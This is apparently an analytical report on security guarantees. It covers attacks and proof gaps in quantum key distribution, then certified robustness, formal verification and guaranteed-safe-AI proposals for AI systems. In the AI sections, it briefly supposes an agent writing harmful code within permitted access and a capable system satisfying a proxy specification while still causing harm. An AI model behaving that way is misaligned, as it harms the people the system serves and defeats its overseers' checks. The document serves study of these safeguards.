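If Alice and Bob do not trust their devices, they have to consider that the manufacturer might be working for Eve. *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Barrett, Colbeck and Kent, 2012) showed that a device from such a manufacturer could reveal an old key when its owner used it again.

On the first day, the device follows the protocol but secretly stores its inputs and outputs. Eve hears which error-correction and privacy-amplification functions Alice and Bob use. On the second day, she hides this information in the quantum signals, and the device uses it to calculate the first day's key. In certain rounds, the device then returns bits of that key instead of measurement results. Alice publishes some of her results as part of the normal test, so Eve can read the key bits among them.

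Suppose a session has a million rounds and Alice publishes a tenth of her results. To leak 1,000 key bits, the device has to replace about 10,000 results, or 1% of the total. If Alice and Bob tolerate slightly more noise than their equipment produces, they will not notice the replacements.

Encrypting the test results stops this leak, but a device can also leak information by making the protocol fail in a chosen session. If Alice and Bob limit themselves to n sessions and destroy the devices after the first failure, Eve learns at most log₂ n bits this way, or about 10 bits for 1,000 sessions. They could offset this with additional privacy amplification, but Barrett and colleagues left a full proof of such a scheme to future work.

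"Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography" offers no complete, practical defence for someone who uses the same device with several partners. A merchant might exchange a key with one customer on Monday and with an attacker, Eve, posing as another customer, on Tuesday. If the device stored Monday's key, it could leak it through Tuesday's test results. Encrypting those results would not hide them from Eve, because she takes part in the exchange. Destroying or permanently isolating each device after one use would work but would be expensive.

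These attacks do not affect ordinary QKD with trusted devices, and there is no reason to expect a device that is merely badly made to encode old keys in its results. The proof that Nadlinger and colleagues used allows devices to remember earlier rounds of the same run, but its guarantee that the key remains safe alongside other protocols holds only if those protocols use different devices.

### What the experiments have achieved

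In 2011, Lo and colleagues called device-independent QKD highly impractical. Two experiments published in 2022 showed that it was possible. In 2026, two groups in China extended it to about 10 km. Lu and colleagues used single atoms, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues used trapped ions (*A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks*). The most recent result in the table is *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (Meiers, Haen and colleagues, 2026).

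| Experiment | Fibre length | Score S | Running time | Secret key | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadlinger and colleagues | 3.5 m | 2.68 | 7.9 hours | 95,884 bits | 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 700 m | 2.58 | 75 hours | None; positive rate only with unlimited data | – |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 km | 2.61 | 624 hours | About 135,300 bits (estimate) | 0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 km | 2.58 | 386 hours | 1,917 bits | 0.001 |
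| Meiers and colleagues | 25 km | 2.75 | About 4 days | None claimed | – |

Nadlinger and colleagues ran the whole protocol, including error correction and privacy amplification, with a failure bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Their ions were only about 2 metres apart. They needed an initial shared key of about 1.2 million bits, more than 12 times as long as the key they produced. The protocol used up only 256 of those bits, though, and left the rest available for later runs.

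Zhang and colleagues entangled atoms in two laboratories 400 metres apart and measured them with an effective detection efficiency of 100%, but they obtained only one entangled pair every 82 seconds. Their 3,342 rounds were too few to produce a secure key, so their reported rate of 0.07 secret bits per round assumes an unlimited number of rounds.

The 2026 experiments used longer fibres but did not place the users farther apart. Lu and colleagues kept all their equipment in one laboratory and sent the photons through coiled fibre, and Liu and colleagues also used coils. Both groups reported positive key rates at about 100 km, but again only for unlimited data. Lu and colleagues also based their estimate at 11 km on a bound of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure, much weaker than the 2022 bound. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁵, they would still have about two-thirds as much key. The newer version of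 the proof gave more than three times as much key as an older version would have given from the same data.

Meiers and colleagues simplified the equipment by measuring the photon directly at Bob's end, so only Alice needs an ion. But in 62% of the rounds that counted as successful transmissions, the ion was in neither of the two states that give a valid result, and they discarded those rounds. The faked test in 2011 shows why discarding rounds is risky. The share discarded was about the same for every combination of measurements, which is reassuring, but Meiers and colleagues acknowledge that this does not close the detection loophole. They also chose which data to analyse after seeing the results, so they did not claim a secure key.

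*Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* (Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two simpler protocols that need no atoms or ions, but so far their key rates have only been calculated.

### The price of fewer assumptions

These rates are far below those of ordinary QKD, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose Alice sends 1.25 billion decoy-state pulses per second through 100 km of fibre that passes 1% of the light, and the error rate is 2%. She and Bob could produce about 1.2 million secret bits per second with perfect detectors, or roughly 100,000 with detectors that miss nine photons in ten. Lu and colleagues obtained 0.06 bits per second over only 11 km, more than a million times less than either figure.

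The entire key that Lu and colleagues collected over 26 days would encrypt about 17 kilobytes with a one-time pad. Split into 256-bit keys for conventional encryption, about 20 for each day of collection, it could encrypt more data, but the security of the messages would then depend on a computational assumption again. Lu and colleagues expect that many atoms working in parallel, better light collection and other improvements could raise the rate above 1,000 bits per second at 10 km, but nobody has yet built such a system.

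An untrusted middle station is much easier to implement. It works with ordinary lasers and inefficient detectors, and it removes the assumption that attackers have exploited most successfully. Its users have to add a second sender and the station, make light from two separate lasers interfere, and still characterise their sources.

Device-independent QKD protects a buyer better against a careless manufacturer than against one working for Eve. Flaws in the source or detectors lower the score and make the protocol abort. To guard against a malicious manufacturer, the buyer would also have to stop the devices from sending out secrets, trust the computers that process the key, and either destroy the devices after use or limit what they could reveal later.

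## Are the proofs complete, and can products be certified against them?

Blinding and the other attacks on equipment did not disprove the theorems, but the theory also had faults. Under an early definition of security, keys that were unsafe to use could count as secure, and many published proofs had gaps. These faults matter for certification because an evaluator needs both a complete proof and a way to check that a product meets the proof's assumptions.

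### A definition that accepted unsafe keys

Early proofs measured secrecy by accessible information, which is how much Eve can learn about the key, in bits, from the best possible measurement of the quantum systems she holds. Theorists considered the key secure if this number was tiny. Shor and Preskill's proof of BB84 used this criterion.

*Locking of accessible information and implications for the security of quantum cryptography* (König, Renner and colleagues, 2007) showed that a key can be unsafe even when Eve's accessible information about it is small. Accessible information only covers the case where Eve measures her quantum systems before anyone uses the key. She can instead store them, wait until Alice and Bob have used part of the key, and then choose a measurement based on what she has learned.

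König and colleagues constructed an example in which Eve's systems contain the last bit of an n-bit key, but only one particular measurement reveals it. The other n − 1 bits determine which measurement that is. Without those bits, she can learn at most e^(−(n−2)/8) bits about the key from any measurement. For a 256-bit key, that is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits.

Suppose Alice uses this key as a one-time pad for a 256-bit message, and Eve can predict the first 255 bits because they are a standard header. Eve compares the header with the encrypted text and recovers 255 bits of the key. She now knows which measurement to make, which reveals the last key bit with certainty and lets her decrypt the only message bit she did not already know.

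Classical data cannot behave like this. If Eve's data were classical and contained less than 10⁻¹³ bits of information about the whole key, it would still tell her almost nothing about the last bit after she had learned all the others. *Locking classical information* (Dupuis, Florjanczyk and colleagues, 2010) describes an even more extreme case, a QKD protocol that passes the old test although leaking a tiny part of the key compromises all the rest.

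This key fails the current definition because its trace distance from an ideal key is ½, far above any acceptable ε. Nothing that Alice, Bob or Eve does later can increase a key's distance from ideal, so the guarantee for a key that meets the definition still holds when Alice and Bob use it.

König and colleagues noted that some proofs already met the stronger definition and that others, including Shor and Preskill's, were easy to adapt. The standard protocols therefore survived. The fault was that the security property, which Bernstein calls S, was too weak. An auditor who checked only the equipment and the mathematics would have missed this.

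### Gaps in published proofs

Mizutani, Sasaki and Kato (2025), in *Protocol-level description and self-contained security proof of decoy-state BB84 QKD protocol*, say that certification requires an explicit description of the protocol that the product runs and a self-contained proof for that protocol. The necessary techniques were scattered across many papers with slightly different assumptions and protocol steps, and it was unclear whether they could be combined.

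Tupkary, Tan and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2025, focusing on decoy-state BB84 with weak laser pulses and threshold detectors. No single publication met all their criteria for a complete proof. Some proofs relied on earlier results based on different assumptions. Others used a technique that did not match the details of the protocol, or prescribed steps without accounting for the needs of real systems.

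A protocol can fall outside a theorem simply because of when Alice and Bob set the key length. Some theorems require them to fix the length and the highest acceptable error rate before they start. If they instead calculate the length from the error rate they observe, they are running a different protocol, which needs a different theorem.

The acceptance test causes a subtler problem. Suppose that under some attack, a statistical estimate is wrong once in ten billion runs, and the attack passes Alice and Bob's test once in a billion runs. The estimate could then be wrong in up to 10% of the accepted runs. A proof has to account for both probabilities. *A consolidated and accessible security proof for finite-size decoy-state quantum key distribution* (Wiesemann, Krause and colleagues) corrected flaws in how earlier papers handled fixed key lengths and acceptance tests.

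Other proofs treated events as independent, or samples as random, when they were not. *Sifting attacks in finite-size quantum key distribution* (Pfister, Lütkenhaus and colleagues, 2016) describes an example. In one common form of sifting, Alice and Bob announced their bases after every round and stopped once they had enough matches in each basis. The proofs assumed the test bits were still a random sample.

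The smallest case has one key bit and one test bit. After the first match, Eve knows that the run will end with a match in the other basis. She measures every later photon in that basis, so she learns the final bit without causing an error. Alice and Bob can prevent this by fixing the number of signals in advance and announcing their bases only after Bob has measured every signal.

Proofs also make assumptions about the public messages. Wiesemann, Burniston and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security framework for practical quantum key distribution with imperfect devices* that almost all proofs assume that Alice and Bob make announcements about a signal only after Bob has measured it, and that every message arrives unaltered. In reality, Eve can delay messages, or tamper with them so that the receiver rejects them.

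Theorists have found that Alice and Bob can close this gap by adding a short authentication step at the end. A proof that assumes perfect delivery then also covers a channel on which Eve interferes in these ways. Tupkary's thesis, *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), contains both a chapter on authentication and a new proof of decoy-state BB84.

### What the newer proofs add

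Mizutani and colleagues give flowcharts for the whole protocol and express each operation as a mathematical map, which makes it hard for an assumption to change unnoticed. Their key rate agrees closely with earlier ones, so the gaps they filled were mostly in the argument, and the earlier formulas for this protocol were about right.

A self-contained proof also makes its conditions easy to find. Mizutani and colleagues list theirs in a table, and known attacks violate several of them:

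| Assumption in the proof | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|
| All of Bob's detectors perform identically | Time-shift |
| Two fixed numbers, the efficiency and the rate of false clicks, describe each detector | Blinding |
| Eve has no other way to learn what is happening inside the devices | Reflected-light probing and radio eavesdropping |

In *A rigorous and complete security proof of decoy-state BB84 quantum key distribution*, Tupkary, Nahar and colleagues (2026) aimed to provide a foundation for certification. Their proof combines authentication, decoy states, finite keys and the treatment of threshold detectors in one framework that theorists can adapt to other protocols. It still assumes that Alice and Bob know exactly how the source and detectors behave.

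Wiesemann, Burniston and colleagues removed that assumption in September 2026. Their proof starts from a set of possible devices instead of one exact description, and guarantees security for the worst device in the set. Suppose a laboratory measures two detectors and finds each one's efficiency is between 19% and 21%. The proof covers the case where one is at 19% and the other at 21%, which requires a shorter key.

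The framework can combine many such uncertainties, including flawed signal states, reflected light, unequal detectors and fluctuating pulse intensities. Wiesemann and colleagues calculated practical key rates for several of them together and published software that lets others do the same for their own equipment. They considered only imperfections that vary independently from round to round. Devices in which one signal affects the next would need an extension of the framework, which they left to future work.

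This approach makes the evaluator's task much clearer, because a laboratory only has to show that a detector stays within stated limits, not that it matches an ideal model. But the detector has to stay within those limits while Eve is attacking, including when she tries to blind it.

### A protocol on sale without a general proof

Decoy-state BB84 had an incomplete proof but turned out to be sound. The coherent-one-way (COW) protocol fared worse. ID Quantique used it in commercial systems before anyone had proved it secure against general attacks at the distances people used it over.

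In COW, Alice encodes each bit by sending a laser pulse in one of two time slots. Bob reads most of the bits by recording when the light arrives. He sends a small share of the light through an interferometer, which checks whether neighbouring pulses are still in phase. Alice sometimes fills both slots to give him more pairs to check. If Eve measured pulses one at a time and replaced them, she would disturb the phase between neighbouring pulses, and Bob would notice.

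COW's equipment is simple, but its check makes the protocol hard to analyse. Its security depends on how each pulse relates to its neighbours, so the many proofs that rely on treating signals separately don't apply directly. For years, theorists could prove it secure only against restricted kinds of attack.

In *Security of Distributed-Phase-Reference Quantum Key Distribution* (2012), Moroder, Curty and colleagues proved a variant of the protocol secure against general attacks. Researchers had expected the key rate to fall in proportion to the fibre's transmission, but the rate this proof guaranteed appeared to fall with the square of the transmission. If the transmission drops from 10% to 1%, a proportional rate falls tenfold, while a quadratic one falls a hundredfold. The result left open whether the protocol itself was weak or the proof underestimated the secure key rate.

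*Upper Security Bounds for Coherent-One-Way Quantum Key Distribution* (González-Payo, Trényi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which Eve uses a measurement that either identifies a signal with certainty or gives no answer. She resends only groups of signals that she has identified, with empty slots at the edges of each group, so Bob's interferometer never compares one of her pulses with an empty slot where a pulse should be. Bob sees normal interference and no errors, and he attributes the missing signals to loss in the fibre.

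They concluded that COW's key rate scales at most quadratically and that every implementation up to then had been insecure. They showed this by calculation and did not report any stolen keys. The failure is still more basic than blinding, because the attack would work even if every component behaved perfectly, so better detectors or closer inspection of the hardware would not have helped. The users needed a proof of security against general attacks and did not have one.

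### What a certificate would mean

Governments certify many security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product against written requirements. A protection profile sets out the requirements for one type of product. ISO/IEC 23837, a two-part international standard from 2023, provides security requirements and test methods for QKD equipment. The European standards body ETSI wrote a protection profile for a matched sender and receiver of the kind used in BB84, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified it in January 2024.

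The BSI's certificate confirms that the profile is a sound set of requirements, but it does not certify any device. A manufacturer that wants a product certified still has to submit it for evaluation.

The profile requires evaluation at level EAL4, which involves examining the product's design and testing it, plus some stricter requirements. The most important of these is AVA_VAN.5, the scheme's highest level of vulnerability analysis. Evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them as an attacker with "high attack potential" would. They rate each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. The product passes only if it resists every attack they find that such an attacker could carry out.

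The evaluation is demanding, but it gives a different kind of assurance from a security proof. It assumes an attacker with limited resources, which the proof does not, and it produces an expert judgement instead of a numerical bound ε. It is useful for QKD mainly as evidence that the device meets the proof's assumptions, although evaluators can only try the attacks they think of.

To prepare a system made by the Russian manufacturer QRate for certification, Makarov, Abrikosov and colleagues analysed its hardware for weaknesses and changed the design to deal with the most serious ones (*Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes*, 2024). Zaitsev and colleagues later found that QRate's detectors show the energy-time effect, which the current standards miss. Certifiers will therefore have to update their lists of attacks and re-examine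 products that have already passed.

Much of the system for certifying products was still missing in early 2026, according to the *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis. Academics interviewed for the report said that a certification body still had to be chosen and equipped. Members of EuroQCI, the European Union's quantum communication programme, were still deciding who would certify products and building facilities to test them. A British project called QAssure had made only a start.

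These accounts make it unlikely that any product held a certificate against the ETSI profile when the interviews ended in January 2026, but they cannot rule out a certification later that year. Suppliers familiar with EuroQCI described a roadmap towards approval by 2029 for information classified as secret.

The delay matters because organisations testing QKD said they would not use it in their wider operations until a trusted outside body had validated it. The study found only eight organisations using QKD in the UK, and every use it identified was for research, a trial or a pilot. Companies typically used sample data or data not critical to their business.

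### What public bodies advise

Several Western security agencies advise against relying on QKD. They prefer post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which uses conventional algorithms based on mathematical problems believed to be hard even for quantum computers. PQC runs in software on existing networks.

The French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies published a joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* in January 2024. They considered QKD practical only for niche uses and not yet mature enough from a security perspective. Their clear priority was to move to PQC or to symmetric keys shared in advance. The BSI was one of the four agencies and certified the ETSI profile in the same month, so its certificate should not be read as an endorsement of QKD.

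The US National Security Agency takes a similar view in *Quantum Key Distribution (QKD) and Quantum Cryptography (QC)*. It does not support using QKD to protect national security systems, and does not expect to approve any QKD products for that purpose unless the technology's limitations are overcome. The limitations it lists include the lack of authentication, the need for special equipment and trusted relays, the difficulty of validating implementations and the risk of denial of service.

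The UK's National Cyber Security Centre updated its position on QKD in August 2025 in *Quantum networking technologies*. It will not support QKD for government or military use. It advises other sectors not to rely on QKD alone, and says that using it should not count as evidence of security under its assessment framework for data in transit. The centre accepts that QKD offers provable security "given a model of operation", so it objects to what the model leaves out and questions how useful the model is in a working network.

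The DSIT study drew on 38 interviews: 15 with academics, ten with QKD suppliers, six with QKD users and seven with suppliers or adopters of other security technologies. It does not represent government policy, and its sample is not statistically representative. It is most useful as a record of the arguments on each side.

| Objection | Critics' case | Reply from QKD researchers and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
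| Implementation | Real devices have side channels, and combining quantum and ordinary equipment adds complexity | The flaws reflect an early stage of development, and testing and better engineering can reduce them |
| Authentication | QKD cannot establish who is at the other end, so users need another method anyway | Every way of distributing keys needs authentication, and QKD still protects recorded traffic |
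| Cost | Users need special hardware, suitable links and new skills | Chips will make devices cheaper, and QKD can share a fibre with ordinary traffic |
| Range | Long links need relays that users have to trust | New protocols, satellites and eventually quantum repeaters will extend the range |
| Denial of service | Anyone who disturbs the line can stop the supply of keys | Systems can store keys in advance |

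### How strong are the objections?

The attacks on commercial equipment support the objection about implementation. Suppliers and academics told the interviewers that such attacks are limited to the devices' immediate surroundings and mostly do not affect the fibre between them. That is true of radio eavesdropping, but Eve can carry out blinding from the fibre link, as in Singapore, where locking the rooms at both ends would not have stopped her.

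Some critics also overstated their case by warning that Eve could take the extra photons from imperfect sources without triggering an alarm. Decoy states already deal with this attack.

Certification could gradually weaken the objection about implementation, but it would not address the one about authentication. NCSC argues that users have two ways to authenticate each other once quantum computers exist. They can use PQC, but PQC can also distribute the keys, so QKD adds little. Or they can share secret keys in advance, which is hard to manage at scale. If 1,000 sites each needed a separate key for every other site, somebody would have to distribute 499,500 keys before QKD could begin.

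The best reply, which Mizutani and colleagues explain, is that authentication based on a computational assumption only has to remain unbroken while the protocol is running. If someone breaks the algorithm ten years later, it will be too late to impersonate Alice or Bob in the old session. But an attacker who records a PQC key exchange today could recover the key if someone later breaks the underlying mathematics. QKD therefore offers protection against future breaks that PQC does not, even when PQC provides the authentication.

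How much this helps depends on the rest of the system. Most users combine QKD keys with AES, the standard symmetric cipher, because a one-time pad would use up too much key. Cryptographers expect AES to withstand quantum computers better than RSA, so the user still gains some protection, but the message's secrecy then depends on a computational assumption.

The objections about cost and range are partly engineering problems, and suppliers can point to progress on them. In March 2025, KDDI and Toshiba sent QKD signals and 33.4 terabits per second of ordinary data through the same 80 km fibre, which suggests that users may not always need a dedicated line. Suppliers also expect to sell small, chip-based devices before 2030, though they have an interest in the outcome.

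Range affects the guarantee as well as the price. The interviewees put the practical limit of a fibre link at about 30 km, while an appendix to the DSIT study gives 100–200 km for standard systems. Over longer distances, most networks use trusted nodes, which receive a key on one link and send it over the next. Anyone who controls a node can read the keys that pass through it. On a 2,000 km line with 100 km links, Alice and Bob would have to trust 19 intermediate sites, and the proof would apply only to each link separately.

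Stored keys can cover short interruptions, but an attacker could keep disturbing the line until the keys ran out. An attacker can also stop ordinary communication by cutting a cable. QKD is more exposed because its users often depend on one fixed link, whereas ordinary networks can reroute traffic.

Most interviewees in the study expected organisations that adopt QKD to combine it with PQC. A system can hash keys from both sources into one, so that an attacker has to break both to learn the result. This would protect users if PQC's mathematics failed or if the QKD hardware had an undiscovered flaw. It also fits the NCSC's advice to other sectors not to rely on QKD alone. The critics reply that for most organisations the extra protection is too small to justify the cost or complexity of a second system. An international bank that took part in a successful QKD trial came to a similar conclusion.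 It prioritised moving its critical systems to PQC and kept QKD under review for a few high-risk links.

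## What guarantees are offered for AI systems, and what do they assume?

Some guarantees for AI systems have the same form as a QKD proof: if the system and its surroundings match a stated description, the system has a stated property. Certified robustness covers how a trained neural network responds to small changes in its input. Software proofs cover the ordinary code around a model. Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that is still mostly a proposal, aims for proofs about an AI system's effects on the world.

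In each case, somebody has to write a precise specification of the property. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A proof can only show that a system meets its specification.

### Certified robustness

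An image classifier is a neural network that gives each picture a label, such as "stop sign". An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture so slightly that people see no difference. Testing can find some of these altered pictures but cannot show that none remain. A robustness certificate is a computed guarantee that every picture within a stated distance of a given picture gets the same label.

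Bound propagation is one way to compute a certificate. It starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. The first neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, the second computes x₁ − x₂, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The network's score is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and a positive score means "stop sign".

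| Quantity | Value at the given input | Range if each input changes by up to 0.1 | Range if each input changes by up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| First neuron | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| Second neuron | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.15 to 1.35 |

The score is always positive for changes of up to 0.1, so the label cannot change and the method issues a certificate. It issues no certificate for changes of up to 0.15, because the calculated range of scores then includes negative values.

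In fact, the label is safe in both cases. Both neurons stay positive throughout, so the score is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which never falls below 0.45. The bound of −0.15 combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, but no single input produces both. Bound propagation can therefore fail to certify a safe label, but any certificate it does produce is correct for the network as described.

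More precise versions track formulas as well as ranges, so they would detect that x₂ cancels out. Neurons that could be either positive or zero within the range are harder to handle, because each follows one of two formulas. An exact analysis may have to consider every combination, and 30 such neurons have more than a billion. Approximations are faster, but their errors build up from layer to layer, which makes deep networks difficult to certify.

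A quicker method describes the whole network's sensitivity with one number, called a Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains the check. Let m be the gap between the highest score and the next, and L a limit on how much that gap can change per unit of change in the input. The label is then safe within distance r if

m > L × r.

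In the example, the neurons can stretch a change by a factor of at most about 2.62 and the final subtraction by at most about 1.41, so L is their product, about 3.70. With a score of 0.6, the check certifies a straight-line distance of 0.6/3.70, or about 0.16. The score doesn't reach zero until a distance of about 0.45, so the certificate is valid but conservative.

### Certificates from random noise

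Randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), produces a certificate without analyzing the network's internal structure. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

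Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The answer cannot change within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, its noisy copies all move by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) for the leading label by d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) for its closest rival by the same amount. Setting the two new values equal and solving for d gives R.

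With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

This is a small distance if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, which moves the picture by √3, or about 1.73, more than the certificate covers. If an attacker instead changes every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

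Users must estimate pA from a sample, so the certificate also has a failure probability, much like ε in QKD. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. A procedure with this confidence level has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a false certificate. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.91.

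### Model size and the remaining assumptions

Murray reports that the most recent work applies Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Murray's own tests used much smaller networks, for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, and took only milliseconds per input. One of them covered a full test set of 500,000 examples.

Smoothing can be applied to a classifier of any size because it uses only the classifier's outputs, but running a large model many times takes a lot of computation. If a model takes 10 milliseconds per picture, 100,000 runs one after another would take about 17 minutes.

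A certificate for a large model still guarantees only that the label for one particular picture stays the same, and that label may be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker changes the picture by no more than the certified distance. A sticker on a stop sign or an unusual camera angle may change it by much more. Distance is an even less natural measure for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

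Most certification methods also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which they round after almost every operation. A verifier is theoretically sound if its verdict is right for the ideal mathematical network, and practically sound if its verdict is right for the network as it runs on real hardware. Murray shows that rounding can make certificates false and presents a check that accounts for rounding. Murray knew of only one other publicly available verifier with this protection for networks of the size tested, and it was much slower. Practical soundness is therefore much less common than readers might infer from the billion-parameter figure.

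### Proofs about the software around a model

A deployed AI model depends on ordinary software, such as an operating system, access controls and the programs that carry out its requests. Engineers can sometimes prove that this code behaves as specified. A typical proof shows that a property holds when the program starts and that no later step can break it, whatever the input. Testing every case is rarely possible, since even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

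Suppose a company lets an AI agent write files in only one folder. A proof about the access controls could show that no sequence of requests lets the agent write anywhere else. This would hold however capable the agent was, because the proof makes no assumptions about how the agent chooses its requests. But the proof would not limit what the agent writes in the permitted folder, so the agent could still write harmful code there, and an employee could copy that code elsewhere and run it.

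In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance. Its goal was to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission. A proof about code can address such an action if the action has to pass through that code.

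Such proofs have taken a lot of work. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says that seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years to verify. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. Verified components have done well in practice. In HACMS, a US military research programme, vehicles protected by them, including a crewed helicopter, withstood determined attacks by testers.

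AI is making the proofs easier to produce. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which are systems for verified programming. A small, separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that found it. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether a model can work out what the code should do.

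ARIA names three ways such a guarantee can fail. The specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit a real one, or the proof may rely on hardware and unverified code that do not work as assumed. The call covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which send data to a system over a network or another digital connection. It excludes physical side channels, tampering with suppliers, misconfigured systems and attackers who trick employees. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

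### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of violating it. In Bernstein's division of a security theorem, the world model takes the place of L and P, the specification is S, and the verifier establishes that S follows.

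Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and, once it starts braking, needs one second and half a metre to stop. The specification requires that the robot never touch a person while it is moving. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot's sensors detect them immediately. While the robot brakes, a person can walk 2 metres towards it. A verifier can therefore prove that the robot is safe if it always starts braking when somebody is 2.5 metres away.

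The proof holds even if a neural network steers the robot in a way nobody understands, as long as a simple controller can always override the network and brake. But if somebody runs at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 4.5 metres, and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover the robot dropping its load on somebody or blocking a fire exit, because neither is in the specification.

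The robot's world model allows for every movement people could make up to a speed limit, instead of predicting where they will go, and the proof has to cover all of those movements. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people and other complex systems, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would probably be too complicated for anyone to check.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a set of cause-and-effect models fully audited by human experts, and level 4 is a model proved to be consistent with the basic laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the society around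 it.

The world model can also be uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for a safety proof that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and the robot makes ten decisions per second. The bound is about 90% after 100 seconds but only 37% after 17 minutes. To guarantee 99.9% over a year of continuous operation, p would have to be about three in a trillion. The bound is cautious, because many errors in the model would cause no harm, but using it to support a strong guarantee over a long period requires an extremely accurate model.

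Specifications become harder to write as a system's task becomes more general. Engineers routinely write them for controllers that must avoid collisions or keep a machine within safe limits. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on who receives it and on many other facts about the world. A designer could specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable system might then satisfy that measure and still cause harm.

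Verifiers are rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Fuzzing, the testing with unusual inputs that Alfassi and colleagues proposed for QKD receivers, is at levels 4 and 5. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can measure how much of the range of possibilities it has covered after a limited time. Level 9 requires a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

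Parts of this approach already exist for narrow systems, including models and specifications for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The 2024 paper also sketches applications such as household robots and medical diagnosis, but none of these is a working system with guarantees. Nobody has yet supplied a world model and specification broad enough to rule out serious harm from a general-purpose AI system.

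### Could the laws of physics make harm impossible?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, where they propose building computers, drones, DNA synthesisers and other sensitive machines so that breaking a safety rule would be "provably physically impossible". In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said the goal was to make harm impossible under the laws of physics, even for a superintelligent system.

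People would write a specification, and a powerful AI system would write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. This combination is called proof-carrying code. Special hardware would run the program only after checking that it came with a valid proof. People would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the program or the proof. One existing proof checker has just 300 lines of code.

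A virus attack, for example, would have to get past several such checks. The design software would not design a dangerous virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and drones would not spread it.

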